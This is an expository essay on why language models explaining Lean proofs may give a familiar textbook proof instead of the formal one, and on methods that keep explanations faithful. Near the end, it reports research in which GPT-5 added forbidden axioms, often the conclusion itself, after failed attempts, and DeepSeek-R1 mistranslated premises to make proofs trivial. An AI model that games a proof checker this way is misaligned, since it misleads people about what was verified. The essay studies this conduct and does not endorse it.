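Needless steps seem to have been common in AI-written proofs, at least until early 2025. For a talk called *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) took Lean proofs from recent AI papers, cleaned them up by hand and put the two versions side by side. Much of the original material was irrelevant, and Macbeth's explanation is that the models didn't grasp the full strength of tactics such as `simp` and `linarith` (a relative of `nlinarith` for linear problems). Each cleaned version came down to a sentence or two. For a problem derived from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, which starts from

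$$\sqrt{3-x} - \sqrt{x+1} > \tfrac12,$$

the key observation is that $\sqrt{x+1} < \tfrac74 - 2x$. It follows by moving the second root to the right and squaring, and the rest is routine.

Another example is AIME 1987 Problem 5, where the task is to find whole numbers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. The cleaned proof uses the bound y² ≤ 517 to restrict y to between −22 and 22, then checks the cases. The familiar solution rewrites the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 and uses the factors of 507. An explainer that gave the factorisation would be describing a different, much nicer proof than the one in the file.

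Cleaning up a formal proof can replace its argument with a different one. Macbeth labels some of the rewritten proofs as cleaned up and others as alternative solutions. An explainer, or a person helping one, needs to make the same distinction. Even if a shorter proof compiles, it is a new proof if its key claim doesn't appear among the goals recorded from the original.

One of Macbeth's alternative solutions illustrates what to look for inside `nlinarith` and similar tactics. The sixth problem of the 1983 Olympiad asks for a proof that, when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle,

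$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \ge 0.$$

The proof observes that the left side is half of

$$(a+b-c)(b+c-a)(a-b)^2 + (b+c-a)(c+a-b)(b-c)^2 + (c+a-b)(a+b-c)(c-a)^2.$$

Every factor is positive or a square, so the sum can't be negative. If an automation tactic had found this combination, the source text might be a single word, and the identity would be the whole argument. Contest books usually begin instead by substituting a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. An explainer that hadn't traced the tactic couldn't know which of the two arguments to give.

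### Proofs that succeed through a fault in the statement

The procedure starts with the statement because a proof can depend on a mistake in it. Suppose someone wants to formalize the fact that squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, and types ℕ, the natural numbers, where they meant ℝ, the real numbers:

```lean
theorem square_smaller (x : ℕ) (h0 : 0 < x) (h1 : x < 1) : x ^ 2 < x := by
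  exfalso
  omega
```

Lean accepts this. The tactic `exfalso` discards the goal and sets out to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses instead. `omega`, an automation tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finds one immediately, since no natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem is true of every such number because there are none. Now suppose an explainer writes:

> Since x is positive, we can multiply both sides of x < 1 by x. This gives x² < x.

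This is the textbook argument, and every step is valid. It would even prove the formal statement. But the reader would think that Lean had confirmed the fact for x = 1/2, when the theorem doesn't apply to 1/2 or to anything else. A faithful explanation would have to include the fact that the hypotheses contradict each other, and anybody who read that would look at the statement.

The fault is visible in the recorded goals. After `exfalso`, the goal is `False` and the only facts available are the theorem's own hypotheses. An ordinary proof by contradiction also has the goal `False`, but it can use the negation of the conclusion. Automation tactics can find a contradiction without an `exfalso` line, so a more reliable test is to replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and run the proof again. If a proof still succeeds, the hypotheses are inconsistent. One can also ask for a concrete example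 that satisfies all the hypotheses.

Lean's conventions cause subtler faults. Natural-number division rounds down, and Yanahama and Sannai give the example of a model that tries to formalize 3/2 = 1.5, leaves out the type of number, and produces the provable statement 3/2 = 1. Lean also requires division to return a value for every pair of numbers, so Mathlib defines x / 0 as 0. Mathematicians who use Lean call such outputs junk values. In a trace, the lemma `div_zero` shows that a proof has used one. The use may be harmless, but it won't appear in a textbook argument, which would assume that the denominator isn't zero.

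Several real cases come from the problems that Paul Erdős posed, more than 1,100 of which stand on a public website. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on the Xena Project blog, describes faults that turned up while he was using Aristotle:

- In the formal version of Problem 480, someone had written m ≠ 0 where they meant n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the slip together with a junk value.
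- Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian had published a real counterexample in 1994, with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize it, Aristotle returned a trivial counterexample with parameters around 2.
- Erdős himself had restated Problem 124 with altered hypotheses, which may have made it much easier than he intended. Aristotle solved the restated version. The 1996 original appears to be still open.

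Readers would likely have soon noticed a wrong explanation of Problem 480. Fan Chung and Ron Graham had proved the intended statement, so an explainer that retold their proof would have contradicted the claimed counterexample in the Lean file. The risk is greater with Problem 56, because the conjecture is false in both the Lean file and the literature. An explainer could have described the counterexample from the 1994 paper, and no reader would have learned that the formal statement was missing a hypothesis.

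Problem 124 also shows that the list of hypotheses a proof uses can resolve a doubt about it. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of Lean problem statements, the formal version initially included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also covered the statement without it.

The same paper gives some idea of how common such faults are. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in a collection that now holds 7,559, and the maintainers report that they mainly find more of them when they inspect what automated provers have proved or disproved. They also audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of those were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove. The other three weakened the intended claim, which lets a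 solver succeed by proving less than was intended. The maintainers call 14 a lower bound. Specialists had reviewed all of these statements, so the rate is probably higher where a solver writes its own statement and nobody reviews it.

There is some evidence that strong models can explain a formal trick when they see one. Yuan and colleagues used snippets from James Hanson's collection of "junk theorems", which exploit conventions such as treating the first element of an empty list of numbers as 0. They asked models whether each snippet would compile and what it meant, and graded the explanations by hand from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.00, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.91, and the older GPT-4o 0.89. These snippets look like nonsense, though, so a model has no textbook proof to give instead. Because `square_smaller` looks like an ordinary exercise, the scores don't measure how often a model would notice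 the fault there.

### Using the solver's own notes

Many solvers write an argument in prose before writing any Lean, and it would save a lot of work if those notes could serve as the explanation. Jiang and colleagues examined how closely the notes match the Lean proofs. Every model whose reasoning they could see worked out a complete informal proof first, without being told to. Among the models with hidden reasoning, only OpenAI's o3 went straight to Lean in its visible output, so it left no notes to read.

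Human experts then classified the errors in proof attempts where the prose was mathematically correct but the Lean failed. One category was misalignment, where the Lean proof was inconsistent with the reasoning before it. They found it in 3 of 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, and in none of 71 by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model.

One of the three attempts concerned the theorem that sin 1° is algebraic, meaning it is a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients. The notes give the standard argument, which expresses sin 1° in terms of $e^{i\pi/180}$, whose 360th power is 1, and uses the fact that sums and products of algebraic numbers are algebraic. The Lean text instead contains an attempt to treat the real numbers as a finite extension of the rationals, which would make every real number algebraic, but π is not. An explainer that relied on the notes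 would have described the standard argument and missed the error in the Lean text.

These counts suggest that notes are usually a fair guide to what a model *tried* to write in Lean, but the counts cover only failed attempts. The best of the 2025 models proved only 3 of the benchmark's 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each, which is too few to say much about accepted proofs. The models also couldn't revise after an error message. A solver that can revise has many more opportunities to depart from its plan, as GPT-6 Astra did with the trace of a symmetric matrix. In one recorded case, Erdős Problem 56, the departure ended in an accepted result. Alexeev set out to formalize the published counterexample, but Lean verified a different one.

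The notes may also come from the wrong attempt. If a solver makes dozens of attempts and keeps the one that compiles, notes from any of the others may describe a different proof. On one problem about field extensions, Jiang and colleagues found that 16 attempts by the same model produced three fundamentally different approaches, each of which experts considered viable.

Notes are still useful because they often name something that appears in the file only as `h7`, or explain why it is there. It is safest to treat them as a list of claims to look for among the recorded goals and lemmas, and to leave any claim that isn't there out of the explanation.

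### What the formal proof does not contain

Some things a reader would like to know, most obviously how the solver found its proof, can't be recovered because they were never in the file. Alexeev mentions Problem 105, for which Wu Xichuan had found a counterexample. The counterexample was not simple to find, but it is entirely straightforward to check, and a formal proof only has to show that it works. An explainer can report from the file what the counterexample is and why it works, but anything it adds about how one might think of it is a guess and needs to be labeled as one.

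Tactics can discard a search in the same way. `polyrith` tries to derive one polynomial equation from others, and when it succeeds, the user replaces the command with the coefficients it found. The file then contains an identity that anyone can verify by expanding brackets, but no record of how the coefficients were found.

When a proof is a long search through cases, the procedure can recover how the proof divides the cases and what it checks in each, but there may be no reason why every case gives the same result. The cleaned proof of the 1987 problem, for example, just tries 45 possible values of y. A model could make its explanation sound more illuminating by bringing in the factors of 507, and that would be better mathematics, but the proof doesn't use those factors.

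In a talk, Macbeth quotes a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which an AI system proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that no human can understand. The procedure would still run on such a file. It would produce many thousands of intermediate claims, probably mostly routine, and deleting steps one at a time would show which ones the proof doesn't need. Choosing the dozen claims worth telling a mathematician would still take judgement, and a model making this choice is likely to favour familiar ones.

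## Why a language model writes the familiar proof instead

No published study appears to have measured how often language models substitute a familiar proof for the formal one in front of them, so any explanation relies on related experiments, mostly on solving problems or translating prose into Lean. Four causes are plausible, and several could operate together. The theorem's name or statement may lead the model to recall a proof it already knows. The formal text may be so hard to follow that the familiar proof is much easier to write. The model may have trained on formal proofs paired with standard prose. Graders may also give full marks to any valid, readable proof.

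### The theorem calls up a known proof

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes appears in far more books than Furstenberg's, so a model that reads this theorem at the top of a Lean file is likely to continue with Euclid's argument, even if the file gives a different proof. The model doesn't need to have memorised any particular text, because it can recall the idea of a proof and put it in new words. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before, and warns against applying it to every correct recall.

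Researchers test for this kind of recall by altering a well-known problem so that the usual solution no longer works, which takes more than changing the numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple alterations, which leave the solution method intact, from hard ones, which might remove a symmetry that the method relies on.

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 annotators collect classic puzzles and make the smallest change to each one's wording that would require a completely different solution. One original asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions and never meet. On 158 pairs of text problems, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.46 out of 100 on the originals to 22.66 on the altered versions, and OpenAI o1's fell from 86.08 to 29.87. The models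 might have taken the alterations for typing errors, so the researchers added a prompt guaranteeing that the problems were correct and asking the models to follow the literal wording. That raised o1's score to 41.01, but the average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47.

A low score on an altered problem can mean that the model missed the alteration, or that it registered the alteration and used the familiar solution anyway. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, distinguished these cases using 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle is Fibonacci's question about breeding rabbits, but with rabbits that are "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model reinterpreted the condition as "temporarily infertile" and went on to the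 Fibonacci numbers. A judge model decided whether the opening paragraphs of each answer reflected the problem's actual conditions, and the researchers then computed accuracy over only the answers that passed. The table gives results on the puzzles, in per cent, for models whose extended reasoning users can switch on and off.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Answers reflecting the conditions | Correct, among those |
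|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | off | 84.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 96.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 86.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 97.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 94.1 | 69.4 |

Extended reasoning made the Qwen3 models more likely to register the condition but, when they did register it, about half as likely to get the answer right. It made almost no difference to Gemini, so the effect doesn't hold for all reasoning models.

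Jang and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each paragraph of an answer was to the solutions of the original and altered problems. Accuracy dropped sharply only once roughly 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one. In the reasoning models, that share tended to grow as the answer went on. If the same happens when models explain proofs, a long explanation could start with the Lean proof and drift into the textbook proof.

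All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Current ones are far more capable but haven't entirely lost the habit. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a task with inconsistent data. Several answers from Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 match the solution obtained by ignoring one gauge reading, so the models in effect solved a consistent version of the problem. One task isn't enough to show how common this is. For research mathematics, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the evaluation platform MathArena turns theorems from paper abstracts into false statements that look as plausible as possible, which makes it risky for a model to rely on recognising the theorem.

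The familiar solution to an altered problem is wrong, so a model that checks its work may catch the mistake. In an explanation, the substituted proof is correct and passes the same check, which should make recall more troublesome there. But an altered problem may differ from the original by a single phrase, whereas a formal proof gives the model pages of text indicating that the argument is not the familiar one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

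The closest experiment has models translate a whole proof, though from prose to Lean. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in an informal proof, or deleted the justification of one step, and checked whether the Lean output kept the change. If a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change the second equation to 2x = 16. A faithful translation must then contain `2 * x = 16`, even though that step is false. The seven models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly failed to keep such changes and often restored the original. They suggest that training biases a model toward content that looks plausible given the statement and the surrounding proof.

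Another, more innocent explanation is that four of the seven models are provers, trained to write Lean that compiles, which a false step would prevent. An explainer doesn't face that pressure, because every step it reads has already passed the kernel. Still, the experiment shows that supplying a proof isn't enough to stop a model from writing what would usually appear there.

A model that recognises a familiar problem doesn't always give the stock answer. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 standard computing problems in various guises, and the model's reasoning named the textbook problem about 70% of the time. It did so almost as often (69%) when the researchers had inverted the problem, but then it often added that this was *not* the textbook problem. Other models were less careful in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), where several seemed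 to assume that a game called "fric-frac-froe" ends in a draw because tic-tac-toe does.

### The formal proof is hard to follow

Inventing the pairing argument might be easier than reconstructing what the 13 Lean tactics do, even for a model that had never seen the 1984 contest problem.

Longer formal proofs make this worse. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues argue in *Lost in Transmission* (2025) that language models struggle with tasks that require reasoning over large parts of the input, because their internal mechanism for moving information has limited capacity. One of their examples is graph reachability, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Working out which of several hundred lemmas a theorem depends on is a task of this kind. Giving a model the method doesn't guarantee success either. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models given the exact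 algorithm for a puzzle still failed at about the same points as they did without it.

The most direct evidence on how models read formal proofs comes from Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025), in *ProofTeller*. They took 50 machine-generated, verified proofs from each of three domains and imagined a reader for each:

- **Biology:** proofs about the classification of cell lines, for a 10th-grade student.
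- **Recipes:** proofs about allergens and diets, for a 6th-grade student.
- **Drones:** proofs that a drone in flight is in a critical situation, for its pilot.

Two graduate students and nine models received the same proofs, and for each one they picked up to three steps that contributed most to the conclusion, summarised the proof, and wrote a short message to the reader. One drone proof shows what can go wrong. It derives a warning of damage from a damaged rotor and a risk of physical damage, then derives a general warning from that, and finally a level-5 warning. GPT-4o mini and other models chose the steps about the warning and its level. The human annotator chose the steps about the rotor and wrote, "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!"

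To compare the choices across all proofs, the researchers defined the depth d(v) of a step v as the length of the longest path to it from the conclusion. For a set S of k chosen steps, the mean normalised depth is

$$\bar d(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{d(s_i)}{\max_u d(u)},$$

where the maximum runs over all the steps u in the proof. It is 0 if someone chooses only the conclusion and 1 if they choose only the deepest starting facts. People averaged about 0.4, and at least 0.5 on the drone proofs, with choices spread over nearly the whole range. Most models stayed close to the conclusion, and none reproduced the human spread. The smallest, SmolLM3-3B, came closest to the human average, though it sometimes named the conclusion itself as the most important step.

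Five people then rated the writing of four models and the students. The table shows their average scores. Faithfulness is whether the proof supports every statement. For a summary, coverage measures whether it includes all the key steps and the conclusion.

| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 |
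| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 |
| Human annotators | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 |

The best models covered nearly as much of the proof as the students did, but they made more claims that the proof didn't support. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, repeatedly wrote that two classes were "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one contained the other.

Choosing steps near the conclusion may also have made the messages less useful. An expert rated messages for 20 drone proofs where the model had chosen such steps. Three of the four models scored lower for appropriateness than their averages in the main study, while the fourth, Mistral, scored higher. The comparison is rough because the main averages cover all three domains and came from other raters.

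In a 2026 extension, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether the intermediate steps help. GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral wrote one set of messages from full proofs and another from only the starting facts and rules that the conclusion needs. Seven experts compared the messages in 120 pairs, 40 each on drones, recipes and biology. On drones, they preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of pairs and the other in 7.5%. On recipes, most pairs ended in a tie or without a majority. On biology, they preferred the message written without the intermediate steps in 45% of pairs and the one written with them in 17.5%.

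*ProofTeller* shows that a model can write fluently about the end of a proof while leaving out the middle. The models didn't substitute familiar proofs, because the proofs they were given have no well-known alternatives. With a well-known theorem, a familiar proof could fill the gap. The models were also small, none of them close to the best of 2026, and the proofs had at most 75 steps and needed no research mathematics. The instructions recommended messages of about 20 words, which leaves little room for more than a conclusion and a reason.

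The calculus experiment by Hattrori and colleagues provides similar evidence. GPT-4.1-mini departed further from the original proofs when it condensed a whole proof at once than when it first wrote a sub-proof for each intermediate goal and built the full proof from those. Recall of the theorem alone can't explain the difference, because the theorems, formal proofs and model were the same in both cases. The difference probably came from how much the model had to condense at once.

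Strong models don't seem to struggle with Lean's notation itself, since GPT-5.5 explained short, bizarre snippets almost perfectly in tests by Yuan and colleagues. If current models substitute a familiar proof because the formal one is difficult, they should do so mainly when the file is long or relies on automation tactics. A more capable solver would also be expected to produce such files.

### Training pairs match formal proofs with standard prose

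A model can learn to translate between Lean and prose from paired examples, and another language model can write the prose for them. Gui and colleagues mention FormL4, a dataset built from Mathlib proofs that GPT-4 translated into prose. If GPT-4 sometimes gave the textbook proof instead of Mathlib's, a model trained on these pairs would learn to treat the substitution as a correct translation. No one seems to have checked such a dataset for substituted arguments.

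Prose that people have already written carries a different risk. Contest problems come with standard solutions, and a prover can supply Lean proofs of the same problems. If someone matched the two automatically by theorem, a solution and its Lean proof might use different arguments. For example, the pairing argument for the 1984 problem would be matched with 13 tactics that prove it another way, and the model would learn to produce the pairing argument from those tactics. This example is hypothetical, and it is unknown how many training sets contain such pairs.

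The instructions used to create some datasets do require fidelity. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) turns formal proofs into prose with a prompt that requires a faithful translation, including the logical relations within each step. Under the same prompt, the model must also use mathematicians' customary phrasing, favor the natural order of human language over the order of the formal proof, and replace concepts that mathematicians would find unusual with explanations supplied alongside. A good human translator would do much the same, but small changes toward custom can add up. For example, a model might restate Mathlib's definition of an even number, r + r, as "a multiple of 2", which makes it easier to switch to the proof by remainders.

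*AIProver* uses a stricter prompt for proofs in Mizar, an older formal language. The model must write one matching proof that establishes the claims in the source's order, and it must not add mathematical facts that the source lacks. A model trained on pairs made this way should learn not to substitute a different proof, as long as the model that wrote the pairs followed the prompt. Of the four causes, this one has the least evidence for or against it.

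### Graders accept any valid proof

Companies also train language models by having people or other models score their answers and then making high-scoring answers more likely. A grader who checks only that the prose is clear and correct and proves the right theorem will give a textbook proof full marks, and may even score it higher than a faithful account of Lean writing out 98 terms.

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) finds the same gap in the common philosophical view that an informal proof justifies its theorem because a formal derivation underlies it. If the derivation only has to exist, the same one supports every informal proof of the theorem equally well, however different their strategies. Crediting one particular proof also requires a standard for how its prose must correspond to the derivation, and a rubric for grading explanations needs such a standard too.

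In the biology part of *ProofTeller*, experts more often preferred the message written without access to the proof's intermediate steps. Their instructions asked for a brief message that stated the conclusion and gave a reason, but did not ask them to check whether it followed the proof. One message they liked named a specific cancer, glioblastoma, while the other message referred to "cancer models". Training on such preferences would reward details that make an explanation sound informed, whether or not they reflect the proof.

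Careless graders make the problem worse. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* notes that even wrong solutions can look good at a glance, especially to readers with limited mathematical knowledge, and a substituted proof has no error for a grader to find. But graders can judge faithfulness when the rubric includes it. The five raters in *ProofTeller* agreed closely on whether summaries were faithful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The rubrics AI companies use to train models to explain formal proofs are not publicly known.

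The best evidence against this cause comes from an experiment in which models could cheat a proof checker. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and prove or refute the stated conclusion. The models wrote their own axioms, and Lean doesn't check whether an axiom matches the English, so a model could have "proved" anything by adding a convenient axiom. Kim and colleagues call it gaming when a proof compiles only because the translation is unfaithful.

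The researchers found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and proof in one pass. When the models could choose which answer to prove, 94–98% of their definite answers were right. In other runs, the prompt told the models which answer to prove, including wrong ones, and they reported failure in 40–76% of the cases that compiled. Adding a hint that a literal translation might not be enough didn't change the overall results. Of the 124 wrong answers from all single-pass runs, 77% came from translations that a judge model rated as faithful.

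Splitting the task in two caused more trouble. The model first set the axioms and was then told to write the proof without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 cases across 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion the model was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start in a way that made the proof possible, and the judge could miss the error.

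So models don't automatically exploit a gap in the checking. That weakens the fourth cause but does little against the first, because these logic problems have no textbook proofs to recall. The models could also answer "Uncertain" or "Failure", while people who ask for an explanation rarely offer the option of saying that the proof is too hard to follow. GPT-5's added axioms show that a model may abandon the faithful approach when it fails, even when explicitly told to stick to it.

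### What the model reports about its own reasoning

Asking the explainer whether it followed the Lean proof won't settle whether it did, because a model's stated reasoning can sound plausible without reflecting what led to its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

Kim and colleagues found recent examples in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible. One problem concerned "a design by Max". The model translated this as a design that Max *adores* and acknowledged the change in its reasoning. It then reasoned that the answer was uncertain, but answered "True". The correct answer was "False", and the judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the change of meaning. In another problem, a premise said that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was about the last summer Olympics.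 DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a statement about the Games "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. The final Lean text does not show that the model had considered another reading.

Visible reasoning can reveal a substitution that the finished explanation hides, for example if the model mentions "the standard proof" before it has worked through the file. The absence of such a remark is little evidence that the model followed the file. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which someone who reads a model's reasoning on one question should be able to predict its answer to a related one. By that standard, a model that claims to have followed the topology in a file containing Furstenberg's proof should write a quite different explanation when the file contains Goldbach's proof.

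## Writing an explanation that stays with the formal proof

Someone who asks a language model to explain a Lean file usually can't change how the model was trained, but they can choose what text to give the model, how much it has to condense at once, and what form its sentences take. The simplest procedure puts the whole formal proof into one prompt. Other procedures translate the proof step by step, build a summary upward from its subproofs, or link the prose to the Lean code. A familiar proof can enter the explanation at a different point in each procedure.

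Programs translated formal proofs by fixed rules long before language models could. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) describes several of them. One, Proverb, put proofs from a system called Ωmega into English at a level of detail that the user chose. A translator like this can't substitute a textbook proof, because it contains rules for wording and no stored proofs. The prose is worse as a result. In the Ωmega account of why √2 is irrational, variables have names like `dc_263`, and nearly every sentence lists its premises again.

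### One prompt for the whole proof

*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, uses a single prompt to have a model summarize a finished Lean proof in prose. The prompt calls the Lean proof authoritative and tells the model to preserve its logical direction and dependencies, and to add no argument or technique that the supplied material doesn't support. It also asks for a concise, self-contained explanation rather than a line-by-line description. These instructions are sensible, but the model writes the whole argument in one pass, so it can switch to a familiar proof at any point without the text showing where. There is also no automatic safeguard to add. *AIProver*, which trains a model to translate from prose into Lean, leaves faithfulness to the proof out of its training reward on the grounds that no reliable check for it exists.

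Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Herald*, document a case of substitution under a similar procedure. They compared their own prose translations of Mathlib with an earlier dataset, Open Bootstrapped Theorems. For that dataset, a model wrote a prose statement and proof for each Lean theorem and then distributed the prose through the Lean text as comments. One theorem says that the complex exponential function has derivative exp(x) at every point x. The Lean proof bounds the error of the straight-line approximation when |h| < 1:

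$$|\exp(x+h) - \exp(x) - h\exp(x)| \le |\exp(x)|\,|h|^2$$

As h approaches 0, h² shrinks faster than h, so the error becomes negligible beside h, which is what it means for the derivative to be exp(x). The argument in the comments is different. It is that the function is differentiable because it is Lipschitz continuous near x, meaning that its values differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs.

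The Lean proof never uses Lipschitz continuity, and the argument in the comments is also wrong, since the absolute value function is Lipschitz continuous but has no derivative at 0. An expert would notice this error, but a stronger model might have written a valid proof from the power series of exp in the comments, which would then have looked like a careful annotation of the code. Gao and colleagues discuss too few examples from each dataset to estimate how often this happens, but they do show that mismatched pairs of Lean and prose have circulated as training data.

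### Translating step by step

For Herald, Gao and colleagues had a model translate each line of the Lean proof before combining the translations into a complete proof. For each line, a program called Lean-Jixia extracts the tactic and the goal before and after it. The researchers added human-written explanations of the logic behind each kind of tactic. The model also receives the theorem in Lean and in prose, along with any comments that Mathlib's contributors wrote about it. Definitions are translated first, so their prose versions are available for the theorems that mention them. Herald contains about 44,000 pairs of formal and prose proofs made this way.

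An explanation can follow a formal proof line by line without showing the reader why a line is there. For the exponential function, the resulting explanation follows the Lean proof closely, including a line that establishes 1 < 2. The proof needs this fact because 1 and 2 are the exponents of h and h², and it is why h² shrinks faster than h. The explanation includes 1 < 2 "by direct calculation" but doesn't give its purpose.

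The excess detail can be tiresome too. One Mathlib theorem is that, for a whole number p greater than 1, the p-adic norm of p is less than 1. The norm equals 1/p, and a mathematician would stop there. Herald's prose also cites the general rule that 1/a < 1 exactly when a ≤ 0 or a > 1, and checks that one of those conditions holds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail is closer to formal language than to ordinary mathematical writing.

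When the model combines the translated lines, it can again substitute a different proof. One of the paper's examples is a one-line Lean proof that splitting a matrix into two blocks of columns and joining them again gives back the original. The step-by-step translation considers the two blocks separately and simplifies. The combined version is much longer and adds a chain of equations for each block. These equations are correct and probably close to what `simp` does. With a less routine call to `simp`, a model that filled the gap this way would be guessing, and its best guess would often be the textbook argument.

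Gao and colleagues conclude that starting with individual lines ensures that the prose reflects the formal proof's strategy. They support this with examples that they selected and analysed themselves, and they give no error rate for the proofs.

### Building summaries upward from subproofs

Hattrori and colleagues drew on Herald for their five-stage method, but they constrained the model more tightly at the first stage and organised the later condensing around the structure of the Lean proof.

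1. **Library descriptions.** A model writes a prose description of the definitions and theorems in Lean and Mathlib, beginning with the files that depend on no others. When it reaches a later definition, descriptions of the earlier ones are available.
2. **Extraction.** A program records every tactic in the proof, the goal before and after it, and the library results it mentions.
3. **Templates with slots.** Each kind of tactic has one or more sentence patterns, which the researchers wrote by hand. The program selects a pattern and the model fills in the blanks, using the recorded goals and the library descriptions.
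4. **Dependency tree.** The program works out which steps serve which intermediate claim and arranges the sentences as a tree, with the theorem at the top.
5. **Summaries from the bottom up.** The model writes a short proof of each intermediate claim from the sentences beneath it. It then uses these short proofs to write the proof of the next claim up, until it reaches the theorem.

Their Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even produces this tree:

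```
theorem: a + b is even
├── intro: a = r1 + r1 and b = r2 + r2
├── have: a + b = (r1 + r2) + (r1 + r2)
│   ├── rw: regroup the right-hand side
│   ├── rw: replace a and b
│   └── rw: regroup the left-hand side
└── exact: r1 + r2 is the required number
```

For the first `rw`, which uses two library theorems about addition, the program selects the pattern "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." For the second, which uses the facts about a and b, it selects a pattern with a slot for assumptions. Sentences like these have no obvious place for the proof by remainders, because none of the recorded goals contains a remainder. The model then condenses the three `rw` sentences into a proof of the intermediate equation before writing about the theorem as a whole.

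A substitution is therefore most likely in the last stage, where the model writes freely and the researchers set it to vary its output more than when it fills in templates. Automation tactics are another weak point, as they were for Herald. When `nlinarith` finishes a proof in a single step, the record contains a goal before it and nothing after, so a template can only repeat that the goal follows.

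### How well the recursive method worked

The researchers tested the templates on 1,242 steps from 38 Lean proofs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the explainer. They switched the templates and the library descriptions on and off. The first author then put each sentence into one category. The table gives percentages of all steps.

| Templates | Library descriptions | Correct | Wrong | Too little information | Unneeded content | Lean syntax left in |
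|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 89.05 | 5.15 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 0.40 |
| yes | no | 83.09 | 8.05 | 4.51 | 3.46 | 0.89 |
| no | yes | 53.95 | 2.50 | 18.80 | 24.40 | 0.40 |
| no | no | 53.22 | 3.54 | 18.44 | 24.48 | 0.32 |

The templates helped most, almost entirely by reducing the number of sentences that said too little or too much. Wrong sentences became more common with templates, which Hattrori and colleagues attribute to length, since a fuller sentence has more room for error. Even the best setting left about 64 wrong sentences, or between one and two per proof. The library descriptions helped only in combination with the templates.

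Even when a model describes every step correctly, its explanation may not be faithful, because it can lose part of the argument when it condenses those descriptions. The researchers therefore compared explanations of 17 of the proofs written with and without recursive summaries. Four had serious faults when the model condensed everything at once, and none did when it summarized recursively. One example is the theorem that 0 is the greatest lower bound, or infimum, of the positive real numbers. The textbook first shows that the infimum is at least 0, then that it can't be positive, because half of it would be a smaller positive number. The recursive version derived both parts, but the version condensed all at once never derived the first and cited it near the end as a "prior conclusion".

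Four faults against none is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, four faults would all come from the same method about one time in eight.

A deeper problem is that the scores for whole proofs can't distinguish following the formal proof from remembering a familiar one, since the two were the same by design. The researchers formalized the 17 proofs by hand, keeping the textbook's structure, and the 108 key points they looked for in the explanations also came from the textbook. A model that ignored the Lean file and recited the textbook would have scored very well. The scores can still reveal that a model has garbled an argument.

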